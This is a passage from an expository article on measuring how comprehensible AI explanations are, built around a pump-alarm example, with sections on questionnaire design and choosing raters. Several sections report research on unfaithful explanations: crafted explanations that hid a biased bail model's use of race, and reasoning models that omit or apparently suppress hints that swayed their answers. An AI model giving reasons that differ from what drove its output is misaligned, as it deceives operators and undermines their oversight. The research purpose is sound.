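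The altered case may also be one that never occurs. Worn bearings usually both heat up and vibrate, so the training data may not include a bearing that shakes badly at a normal temperature. A complex model's output for such a case may reflect how unfamiliar the case is more than how important temperature is. The result also depends on the replacement value. On a hot afternoon, when healthy pumps read 2.0, an engineer might reasonably replace the temperature of 3.0 with 2.0 instead of 0. The score would then be 0.4 + 1.0 − 1 = 0.4, and the alarm would still sound.

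Phillips and colleagues describe a variant for images, in which researchers remove the important pixels, retrain the system and measure its accuracy. Retraining makes the altered images familiar to the system, but the researchers are then testing a different model from the one that made the decision.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that developers can also raise both scores by exploiting the difference between ordinary and altered inputs, without changing the model's predictions on ordinary ones. In a task using reports of clinical trials, comprehensiveness for randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's measured performance stayed the same. A waterworks that pays a vendor according to removal scores may therefore get bad explanations that score well.

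Language models are even harder to test. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing a single comma can change a model's answer, and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A model may also still classify a text as positive after a tester deletes every word that expresses a feeling. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this result counts against an explanation citing those words. If the answer does change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have reacted to an unnatural prompt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

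Removal tests can still be useful for a pump monitor with a dozen sensors, where an engineer can choose realistic replacement values. Even then, a large drop in one test is only modest evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Explanations designed to mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, examined whether people would accept a bad model if they saw a suitable explanation of it. They first showed that an explanation can match a model's output in every case and still attribute that output to the wrong input. In the pump example, if vibration and temperature always rose and fell together, a model that used only temperature would raise the same alarms as a rule that used only vibration. Comparing their outputs on real cases could not reveal that the vibration rule was the wrong explanation.

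Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use to decide whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most wanted to see previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the desired facts. They also built three explanations of the model, each of which matched its output in at least 97% of test cases.

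Forty-one of the students each saw either the model itself or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model said yes, as did 10% of those whose explanation included race and gender along with the desired facts. When the explanation included neither the desired facts nor race and gender, 70% said yes. When it included the desired facts but not race or gender, 88% said yes, although the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

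Each group had only about ten students, and they judged whether they trusted a whole model rather than how comprehensible one decision was. The differences between groups are still too large to dismiss, and the students' written reasons confirmed that they had looked for race and gender. Another six students could ask for different explanations of the same model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. This suggests that letting users question a system may protect them better than showing them a single polished explanation, though six people are too few to establish this.

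### Reasons that language models state

A language model could write the line of text under the operator's bars, and such models can also explain their own answers. Many write out step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), this reasoning is faithful only if the relevant information passes from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer. If the information bypasses the reasoning, the text may read well and even fit the answer without having produced it. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the problem in terms of proofs, saying that the text may set out a valid route to the answer that differs from the one the model took.

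Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and looking for cases in which the hint changes the model's answer. A faithful explanation should then mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used this test with six types of hint, 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Depending on the model, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had influenced the answer. The rate for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion was 53.9%, among the lowest of the six types.

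A keyword count found acknowledgements of a hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but in only about 28.6% of their answer text. This gap matters because operators will often see only the answer. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A keyword count can't establish suppression, because a shorter answer has less room to mention anything. Three ways of classifying the same cases also gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

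Even when the reasoning text omits nothing, readers may not be able to tell which parts of it affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped the text after each step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps read almost alike, each raising the possibility of an error. One made no difference, while the other exposed a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models trying to identify the consequential steps from the text did better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of what the data would have allowed. Du and colleagues worked mainly with small models and did not ask people to judge the steps.

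In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning affect later ones. They removed single sentences from two models' reasoning on school-level maths problems and recorded whether the model then wrote a later sentence differently. Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions asking which of four sentences had changed a given later sentence when removed. They were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and neither education nor experience with AI made a difference.

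In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints, but the right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." This shows how far a reader's explanation can be from the model's process. The test was narrow, however, because removing a remark like that may change what the model writes next without changing its answer to the problem. The result is therefore better evidence of how well readers understand which sentences influence later ones than of how well they understand the reasons for the answer.

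A model's explanation can also depend on different parts of the prompt than its answer does. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) ranked the words in several thousand prompts by their influence on a model's answer and by their influence on its explanation, then compared the two rankings. The match was usually weak and varied widely between explanations of the same answer. On one set of common-sense questions, the rank correlation averaged 0.05 for the worst of five explanations of each answer and 0.32 for the best, where 1 would be a perfect match.

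The words an explanation drew on matched those its answer drew on about as closely for wrong answers as for right ones, so a correct answer is not evidence of a match. Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to write explanations that matched their answers better, and the answers did not become less accurate.

### How people rate unfaithful reasons

Ratings would give some warning of unfaithful reasons if those reasons also sounded less convincing. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) offers some support for this, finding that plausibility and faithfulness tended to rise together and that larger models did better on both. However, the language model GPT-4o gave the plausibility ratings, the sample was small, and the comparison was between models. Such a correlation might help a buyer choose between two models, but it would not help an operator judge the explanation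 for a single alarm, because a generally better model can still give a false reason in a particular case.

Explanations can also change how people rate the decision itself. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible the answers to 200 common-sense questions were, and reports that reasons written by language models shifted these ratings, sometimes in favour of implausible answers. People need little help with common-sense questions, so the effect could be larger for judgements about pumps. An operator's high rating of an alarm may therefore partly measure how persuasive the accompanying text was.

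### The objection that faithful explanations may be useless

A critic could reply that a faithful explanation is no use to an operator who can't understand it. The list of sensor tags is faithful, but it doesn't help her at 02:40. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation can be too technical to support a decision, and Phillips and colleagues accept that a brief explanation may have to omit detail. In their example, a professor of neuroscience explains the same finding differently to a colleague and to an undergraduate. If operators benefit only from what they understand, perhaps developers should optimise comprehensibility and leave faithfulness to the engineers.

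The objection shows that faithfulness alone is not enough, but comprehensibility can't replace it, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue. The two goals don't always conflict. The faithful explanation "Bearing temperature far above normal" is as short and clear as the false sentence about vibration. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a language model could put a complicated faithful explanation into plain words, followed by a check that the wording has not dropped or invented a cause.

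Optimising for ratings alone would also give developers the wrong incentive. A team that rewrites explanations until operators rate them highly may only have learned what operators like to read. Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue, because convincing people is the explainer's aim rather than a property of the explanation.

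Comprehensibility and faithfulness need separate tests. Users judge whether they can follow an explanation, and engineers test, without asking users, whether it matches the model. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend grading faithfulness by degree instead of passing or failing a whole method, since every explanation simplifies and will fail in some case. They also suggest assessing faithfulness for particular kinds of input or even single decisions, which suits comprehensibility ratings because these also concern single decisions.

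### Pairing each rating with a faithfulness check

To check an explanation later, the waterworks has to save the readings, model version and score that produced the alarm, along with the exact bars and text the operator saw. If a language model wrote the explanation, regenerating it is not enough, because the new version may give a different reason.

An engineer then replaces the reading named in the explanation and recomputes the score. The replacement values should come from healthy periods of the same pump at a similar load and in similar weather. Using twenty such values instead of one shows how often the alarm would have stopped. Readings that normally change together, such as those from two probes on one bearing, should be replaced together. The engineer also repeats the procedure with the other readings, since a drop in the score means little if replacing any other reading causes the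 same drop.

When a language model both makes the decision and explains it, the engineer can alter the reading that the explanation names, run the model several times on the altered prompt and as many times on the original, and compare the decisions. A second method of measuring influence is worth adding for a sample of alarms. Admoni and colleagues found that improvements on one such method did not carry over to another, so a result from a single method may not hold under a different one.

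The result goes into the same record as the rating, but the operator should not see it before she rates. The engineers should also decide how large a drop counts as adequate before seeing any ratings, or they will be tempted to excuse explanations that operators liked. The record for pump 4 would show a rating of 6, an explanation naming vibration, a drop of 0.4 when the engineer set vibration to 0, and a drop of 1.5 for temperature. Alarms like this one should go to the top of the repair list, because the operators are satisfied with them and will not report the fault.

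## Choosing the question and the scale

The operator who rated the pump 4 alarm 6 was answering the question "How comprehensible was this alarm to you?" If the question had been slightly different, the same operator might have pressed 3, and the engineers would have filed the alarm as confusing instead of convincing but wrong. The waterworks therefore has to settle the wording before it collects any ratings. It also has to decide whether one question is enough or it needs a published questionnaire.

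### Three questions about one alarm

Suppose the operator sees one of these statements after the alarm and marks how far she agrees with it, from 1 to 7.

| Statement | What it is about | What could produce a 7 by itself |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand why the system raised this alarm" | One decision | Hearing the pump whine |
| "The explanation was easy to follow" | The wording and layout of one explanation | A short sentence with no information in it |
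| "I understand how the model works" | The model as a whole | Years of working beside it |

The first statement comes closest to the perceived explainability of an individual decision, but the word "why" can be misread. The operator may know why an alarm ought to sound for pump 4 and mistake this for knowing why the system raised one. The wording "The display showed me why the system raised this alarm" ties her answer more closely to the bars. That version suits engineers who are redesigning the bars, but it's wrong for finding out whether operators can make sense of an alarm by whatever means.

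To find out whether adding the bars made alarms more comprehensible, the waterworks needs a question that makes sense both with and without them. The first statement does, but the second only works when there is an explanation to rate.

The third question is best asked at the end of a week. One alarm changes little about how well the operator knows the model, so asking it twelve times in a night would produce nearly the same rating each time. Operators may also overestimate their understanding, as Chromik and colleagues found when they asked people about a whole model.

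Raters don't always notice such distinctions. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, showed 49 people explanations of a model that predicts heart disease, for five patients in turn. Participants rated "This explanation helps me completely understand why the AI system made the prediction" and "Based on the explanation I understand how the model would behave for another patient". The second item's average was slightly higher for all five patients, by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it should be harder to agree with, since a person can follow one patient's result without being able to predict the next. Perhaps the word "completely" lowered ratings of the first item, or perhaps participants answered both items with the same overall judgment.

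Less closely related questions can favour different designs. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) had people study a program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Some saw the important words highlighted, while others saw bars showing each word's importance. Highlighting was associated with higher predictability ratings but lower trust ratings, so a developer's choice of design would depend on which rating they used. Each comparison adjusts statistically for the other rating, so the two ratings may conflict less in the raw averages.

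### Wording, labels and number of points

A *double-barrelled* item contains two claims but allows only one answer. Sivaprasad and colleagues also used the item "This explanation is long and uses more words than required". Someone who finds the explanation long but thinks every word is necessary can't answer accurately. Trust questionnaires have the same problem. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) recommend an item that says both that the tool is very reliable and that "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Most engineers would call a pump very reliable long before they would count on it to work all the time. An item such as "The alarm was clear and justified" should be split in two, because an alarm for a switched-off pump can be clear but isn't justified.

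*Agreement bias* is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. It raises the score when every item is favourable to the system, as in the final versions of the questionnaires by Hoffman and colleagues and by Schuff and colleagues. The traditional remedy is to reverse some items, so that agreeing lowers the score. Hoffman and colleagues tried this with a statement that the explanation contained irrelevant details, but dropped it after many raters found it confusing. Reversed items can also group together in a statistical analysis merely because they are negative, and an analyst may then mistake them for a measure of a separate quality of the explanation.

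A direct question, such as "How well do you understand why the system raised this alarm?" with answers from "not at all" to "completely", avoids much of the bias toward agreement because it gives the operator no statement to agree with. She may still overrate her understanding if she thinks her supervisor wants high scores.

People interpret unlabelled scale points differently. When Schuff and colleagues interviewed people about their draft items, some chose 5 on a seven-point scale but described a neutral opinion. The researchers then labelled all seven points with phrases that earlier research had found to be roughly evenly spaced, with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. A small control-room screen may have room for only three labels, in which case labelling the midpoint matters as much as labelling the two ends.

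The layout needs checking too. Hoffman and colleagues print the strongest agreement on the left, and Schuff and colleagues print it on the right. An operator who answers both questionnaires on one screen could easily reverse all their answers to one of them by accident.

Some qualities are best in moderation, so their scales need labels that put the ideal in the middle. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), raters judged complexity from −2, "too simple", to +2, "too complex", with 0 as the ideal. A waterworks could use a similar scale to ask operators about the amount of text beside an alarm. It should not average the answers as it would ordinary ratings, because one operator's −2 and another's +2 would average to 0, the ideal.

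Seven points allow finer distinctions than five, but only for raters who use them consistently. An even number removes the middle answer and forces people without an opinion to take a side. To put ratings from different scales on a common range, analysts can use

converted rating = (rating − 1) / (number of points − 1)

When ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a 4 out of 5 becomes 0.75 and a 6 out of 7 becomes 0.83. This aligns the ends of the two scales, but someone who chose 4 out of 5 might not have chosen a comparable point out of 7, so researchers should not change the number of points partway through collecting ratings.

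Translation can also change the question. A German operator might read "comprehensible" as *verständlich*, which suits a clearly worded text, or as *nachvollziehbar*, which suggests reasons one can retrace. Operators are more likely to rate the explanation if they read the first word, and the decision if they read the second. Having a second translator put the German back into English will catch some shifts but may miss this one, since both words can come back as "comprehensible". Asking a few operators to rephrase the item in their own words is a better test, and Schuff and colleagues did so even for items in English. The problem also arises without translation, because 61% of the people who rated Sivaprasad and colleagues' English items had another first language.

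### The published questionnaires

#### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, so their scale measures felt understanding. It has eight statements about the tool in general, rather than about a single output, each with five labelled answers. The first is "From the explanation, I understand how the [software, algorithm, tool] works". The others cover whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful to the user's goals, and whether it shows how to use the tool, how accurate the tool is and when to trust it.

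The scale has less evidence behind it than its wide use might suggest. Thirty-five people at a meeting of researchers funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, judged whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful but not essential" in an item's favour, which is lenient. The experts also approved a different first item from the one users now answer. The draft read "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works", which is about whether the explanation is understandable, whereas the final version is about whether the explanation has made the tool understandable.

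Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Eight items worth up to five points each can't add up to more than 40, so the volunteers may have used a longer version. The bad explanations contained false statements and irrelevant details, which made them easy to tell from the good ones. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) later published their measures in a journal article, *Measures for explainable AI*.

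The waterworks could adapt some items to single alarms, for instance "This explanation of the alarm has sufficient detail". Other items are harder to adapt, because an explanation of one alarm can hardly teach the operator how to use the monitor or how accurate it is. An adapted scale is a new questionnaire, so the evidence for the original scale does not apply to it.

#### The System Causability Scale

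The ten statements in Holzinger and colleagues' System Causability Scale cover, among other things, whether the user understood a system's explanations, could adjust their level of detail and received them in time. The user rates each statement from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum divided by 50, so ratings that add up to 34 give a score of 0.68.

That number can't be read as a percentage, because the lowest possible score is 10/50, or 0.20, and a user who answers 3 throughout gets 0.60. A score of 0.68 means an average answer of 3.4, barely above the middle. Dividing by 50 also assumes that all ten items are used. If a translator drops one, the highest possible score is 45/50, or 0.90.

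Researchers usually get one score per person from it rather than one per decision. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, used it in the closing survey of two studies. In one, 12 doctors and trainees diagnosed ten skin images with AI support, and in the other, 104 lay people played 14 games of blackjack with AI advice. Such a score cannot show that a participant found nine diagnoses clear and one baffling.

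#### Understandability items in trust questionnaires

Questionnaires about trust in automation often include a few items on understanding. Körber's 2018 questionnaire has four on understanding and predictability, including "I was able to understand why things happened". "Things" refers to a whole period of use, so an operator can sensibly answer the item after a shift but not after a single alarm. Researchers interested in comprehensibility should score these four items separately, because an average over the whole questionnaire would mix them with items on reliability and general trust.

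An older trust questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, which Hoffman and colleagues reproduce, shows how loosely authors use "understandability". One of its five items under that heading is "It is easy to follow what the system does". Another describes a user who knows how to use the system to make decisions but may not know exactly how it works. An operator with no idea what the model does with its readings could strongly agree with the second item, which would raise her understandability score.

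#### The SIPA scale

The subjective information processing awareness (SIPA) scale builds on the theory of situation awareness, which describes how people perceive, understand and anticipate what happens around them. According to Schuff and colleagues, it has two items each on transparency, understandability and predictability, combined into one overall score. Schrills et al. (2024) contrast this approach with questionnaires in which users evaluate the explanation directly. SIPA measures the user's experience of the system, so it can also be used for systems without explanations, but it doesn't single out one decision.

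#### The perceived system predictability scale

Schuff and colleagues define perceived predictability as how far a user feels able to predict what a system will do. Their scale has three pairs of items, which cover whether the user has seen enough of the system, whether it behaves consistently, and whether the user can tell what it will do. The score is the average of the six answers, each from 1 to 7.

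The researchers began with 60 candidate items. Six experts rated them for relevance and clarity, and after removals and one addition, 40 remained. Twenty online workers then rephrased each item and explained their answers, which led to a revised set of 16. Interviews with five more people reduced the set to 12. Next, 200 people each saw examples of how an invented program sorted coloured shapes into two classes, then rated all 12 items. The researchers had prepared five sets of examples, some larger and some with contradictory examples. They kept the six items that performed best statistically without overlapping too much.

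In this last study, the most predictable version scored about two points higher than the least predictable one. Most of the ten pairs of versions differed less, and the scale didn't clearly separate four of them. Abstract shapes have an advantage here because people have no prior opinion about which class an orange triangle belongs to. Operators do have opinions about pumps, and Schuff and colleagues suspect that familiarity with the subject can make people overestimate how well they can predict a system.

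Predictability differs from comprehensibility, since an operator can find tonight's alarm clear and have no idea when the next will come. One item, "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", comes close to perceived explainability. The researchers dropped another item, about understanding why the system responded as it did, because it meant much the same in more complicated words.

None of the five instruments is about a single decision, as the overview shows.

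| Instrument | Items | Score | What the user rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 8 | Total of answers from 1 to 5 | An explanation of how a tool works |
| System Causability Scale | 10 | Total divided by 50 | A system's explanations in general |
| Körber's understanding and predictability items | 4 | Averaged separately | A period of using a system |
| SIPA | 6 | One overall score from three pairs | The experience of a system |
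| Perceived system predictability | 6 | Average of answers from 1 to 7 | A system's behaviour |

*Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, by Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, separately measures how transparent a technology seems and how much transparency people need from it. A low transparency rating is less urgent when the operator doesn't want to know more, which Riveiro and Thill found was common when an output matched expectations.

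### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Developers of questionnaires usually report *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of how closely the answers to different items go together. With k items, it is

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. Suppose five operators answer three items about the same alarm:

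| Operator | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| **Variance** | **2.5** | **1.0** | **2.5** | **14.5** |

The item variances add up to 6.0 and the variance of the totals is 14.5, so α = 3/2 × (1 − 6.0/14.5) = 0.88. If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the totals would also be about 6.0 and alpha would be about 0. Here, operators who rated one item high mostly rated the others high too, which increased the variance of the totals. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, because five people are far too few for a real estimate.

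An alpha of 0.88 doesn't show that the items measure comprehensibility, because three items about whether the on-screen text is large enough could produce the same value.

A high Cronbach's alpha does not show that a questionnaire's items measure only one thing. Schuff and colleagues report an alpha of 0.780 for a trust questionnaire, which many researchers would accept. They also calculated hierarchical omega, a stricter figure that estimates how much of the variation in total scores comes from a single factor common to all the items. Omega was 0.100 for the trust questionnaire and 0.713 for their own scale. The trust items therefore had little in common as a whole, despite their acceptable alpha.

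Alpha also rises with the number of items. If all items vary equally and the average correlation between them is r, the formula becomes

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a weak average correlation of 0.3, three items give an alpha of 0.56 and ten give 0.81, although the ten are no better individually. Near-duplicate items also raise alpha. The six predictability items have an average correlation of 0.804, which by this formula gives an alpha of 0.961, the value Schuff and colleagues report for the shapes study. An alpha this high partly reflects heavy overlap among the items, even after the researchers had removed the closest duplicates.

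Alpha also depends on the people and systems under study. The same six items had an alpha of 0.874 in the restaurant-review study. Scores were probably more spread out for the shapes program, because its five versions were designed to differ sharply, and a wider spread tends to raise alpha.

For the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation of 0.71 between items, but the same formula gives an alpha of about 0.95 for eight items with that correlation. The reported alpha also appears to come from the 35 experts' judgements of how essential the items were. If so, it shows that experts who valued one item tended to value the others, but provides little evidence about whether users who find an explanation complete also find it understandable.

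### One item or several

For a single item, k is 1, so the fraction k/(k − 1) in the formula divides by zero. The formula fails because there is no second answer to compare with the first. If an operator misreads the only question, nothing else she enters will reveal the mistake. Schuff and colleagues make a related objection to an earlier study that measured predictability with one slider. They write that such an item may be valid, but that nobody has evidence of this without a separate analysis.

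The argument for a single item is that people will answer it. Rating 12 decisions takes 72 answers with a six-item scale and 12 with a single item. At five seconds an answer, that is six minutes per shift instead of one, and operators who tire of the questionnaire may give every item the same rating. Identical answers would raise alpha, so the data would look more reliable while becoming less informative. In Furby and colleagues' blackjack study, using the ten-item scale after each of the 14 games would have required 140 answers per person.

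Extra items may also add little. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations*, raters scored 30 scenarios for understandability, completeness, trust and several other qualities, and most of the average ratings rose and fell together. Perhaps a good explanation is usually good in every respect, or perhaps raters form one overall impression and use it to answer every item. The second possibility would be a reason for caution about all the ratings, including the single item.

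A common compromise is to ask one item after each decision and a full scale at the end. For 12 decisions and a six-item scale, that makes 18 answers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an experiment with a similar design. Participants rated only their understanding and agreement after each explanation, then completed longer questionnaires on trust, social perceptions and explainability after the last scenario. Two items per decision would bring the waterworks' total to 30, but the agreement item would let an operator record that she sees why the system raised an alarm and still thinks it wrong.

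The compromise keeps the differences between alarms, which a score taken only at the end would hide. It also allows a rough check on the single item, because operators who gave high ratings all night should also score high on the closing scale.

But this check concerns differences between operators. A cheerful operator may give high ratings on both measures, and the two would then agree even if her ratings didn't distinguish a clear alarm from a baffling one. The closing scale also rates the whole system, and memorable alarms or a good result may affect the answers. Participants in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, so by the end they knew how well they had done. A high alpha for the closing scale is evidence only about that scale, not about the item on the screen.

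The waterworks can fix much of this in a pilot. It could write six items about a single alarm, ask all six after each of a few dozen alarms, and see how well each item tracks the average of the other five from one alarm to the next. The item that tracks best isn't necessarily the one to keep. Among the predictability items, "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions" is the closest to comprehensibility, yet it had the weakest link to the rest, though still a strong one. Once the single item is in use, the operator can also answer the other five after two randomly chosen alarms per shift, to check that the item still behaves as it did in the pilot. That makes 22 answers a shift, or 28 with a six-item scale at the end.

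### Where the items came from

Anyone who borrows questionnaire items should check the publication where they first appeared. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had 15 people judge loan applications with help from an AI system and different kinds of explanation. Sunny attributes the explainability items to a framework in a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, and describes them as covering correctness, completeness, coherence and contextual utility.

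The seven items in Sunny's appendix are the first seven of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues printed in 2018. The only difference in wording is in the first item, which begins "From the explanation, I understand how" in the original and has "know" instead of "understand" in Sunny's version. The appendix omits the eighth item, about when to trust the tool. Sunny credits Hoffman and colleagues for the trust items, so the attribution of these seven is probably a slip.

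The error still matters to readers who want to know what the scores mean, because anyone who looks for the evidence behind the items under Nauta's name will miss the 35 experts, the eight volunteers and the doubts about both. The description is also misleading about correctness, since the seventh item is about whether the explanation shows how accurate the tool is, and no item is about whether the explanation matches the model.

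Sunny's main text describes answers from 1 to 5, but the appendix gives a range from 1 to 7. The best group's average of 4.15 is about four-fifths of the way up a five-point scale but just above the middle of a seven-point one. The results table is labelled 1 to 5, so that range is more likely. The group that received no explanations scored 2.81 for explainability, even though every item refers to an explanation. Those participants may have rated the recommendation alone or guessed what the questions meant, so the gap between them and the other groups doesn't measure what the explanations added.

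## Choosing raters, decisions and moments for the ratings

Once the waterworks has chosen a question, it has to decide who will answer it, about which alarms, compared with what, and when. Each choice can change the average rating even if the explanations stay the same.

Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where researchers worked in groups and proposed reusable designs for XAI studies. Nobody had yet tried the designs. One recommendation is that engineers check that the explanations match the model before anyone recruits raters.

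### Who should rate

The best raters for the bearing alarms are the operators who will act on them. They are both end users and experts, but a waterworks may employ only a dozen. Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral (2023), in *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI*, note that researchers can recruit ordinary end users in large numbers online, while experts are much scarcer.

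Many researchers settle for participants who aren't experts. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a model. At least 61.8% of the studies used laypeople, and only 8.8% used experts on the subject of the pictures.

This matters because people respond differently to explanations when they know the subject. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) studied how 96 people responded to a system that reads handwritten digits, either familiar numerals or those of Kannada, an Indian script. Familiarity greatly changed how people responded to explanations of right and wrong readings, including how helpful they found the explanations. A student who has never heard a worn bearing is probably in much the same position as someone looking at unfamiliar Kannada digits.

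Substitutes may also rate explanations too generously. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), people at three levels of expertise rated explanations of two neural networks. For one network, the average comprehensibility rating was 4.48 among beginners, 4.05 in the middle group and 3.69 among experts. For the other, the averages were 4.08, 4.19 and 3.75, so experts again gave the lowest ratings, but the middle group gave the highest. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) also found novices more positive than experts, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082). An operator is usually an expert on pumps and a beginner in AI, so the waterworks can't correct students' ratings by subtracting a fixed amount.

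*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends reporting raters' expertise in the subject, in AI and in data analysis. According to the survey, most studies only ask people how much they think they know. Years of work in a control room and certificates are better evidence of expertise.

Suitable professionals can still disagree when they rate explanations. For *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated explanations of automatic control decisions. Average clarity was similar across applications, at 3.52 out of 5 for a greenhouse, 3.38 for a building and 3.39 for a chemical process, but the individual raters agreed little. It is therefore risky to rely on two or three engineers who happen to be free.

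Trainees are the closest substitute, since they will soon use the alarms themselves. Other people need preparation. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) gave crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, a sheet of income statistics and 20 practice cases with answers before they worked with an income-prediction model. Twenty cases can teach someone what a high vibration reading is, but they can't replace years of working with the pumps. Stumpf and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers could stand in for job applicants in a study of hiring software, but expect specialists such as hiring managers to be harder to imitate. Operators are probably harder to imitate too. Students and crowdworkers are still useful in a pilot, where they can find confusing instructions and unreadable labels without using up the few operators.

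### Language models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of explanations overnight. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, replaced the participants in an earlier user study with seven models, which reproduced most of its conclusions. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, extended the approach to 14 models and five human studies. The average correlation between how people and models ranked the explanations was 0.65, where 1 would be the same order. Most of the human results concerned task accuracy or willingness to follow advice, so the correlation is little evidence of how well models can reproduce comprehensibility ratings.

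Kenny and colleagues explain why a model can get the order right while getting the ratings wrong. Two badly calibrated thermometers can still show which of two rooms is warmer, as long as their errors are similar. If a model's average rating for design i differs from the human average h(i) by an error e(i), the order of two designs is safe whenever

|e(1) − e(2)| < |h(1) − h(2)|

Suppose operators would give the bars an average rating of 5.4 and a one-sentence explanation 5.0. A model that overrates the bars by 0.2 and the sentence by 0.8 would give them 5.6 and 5.8, and the waterworks would choose the wrong design. If the model overrated both by 0.8, the bars would still rank higher. Models are therefore least dependable for comparing nearly equal designs, where evaluators most want help.

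Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, come closer to measuring comprehensibility. They had 14 language models and 216 crowdworkers rate explanations of film recommendations on six items, one of which was "The explanation helps me understand why I saw this recommendation". Averaged over all six items, people and models both rated the plainest of five designs lowest. The models gave their highest ratings to a design based on the user's viewing history, which people ranked fourth. People preferred a design in which another language model wrote the explanations with no information about the user's tastes or how the recommender worked, so the reasons were invented. The people's averages for the top four designs differed by less than 0.15, so their exact order means little. It is clearer that people disagreed with each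 other much more than the models did, so an evaluator who plans a study from model ratings will expect far less variation among operators than there is.

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.693, between ratings by the model GPT-5.4 and by 48 crowdworkers. It was calculated from 32 pairs of average ratings, one pair for each of four explanations on each of eight qualities. In a larger set of ratings, the model's average was 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. Much of the correlation could therefore come from the model and the crowdworkers both rating explanations higher on clarity than on actionability, which doesn't help anyone choose between explanations. For single qualities, the correlation ranged from −0.89 for actionability to 1.00 for perceived simplicity, and was 0.39 for clarity. None of these figures is reliable, because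 each is based on only four explanations.

None of these comparisons involved plant operators. A language model could reasonably help the waterworks cut twenty draft displays to three or four, but it shouldn't supply the ratings used to choose among those.

### Which alarms to show

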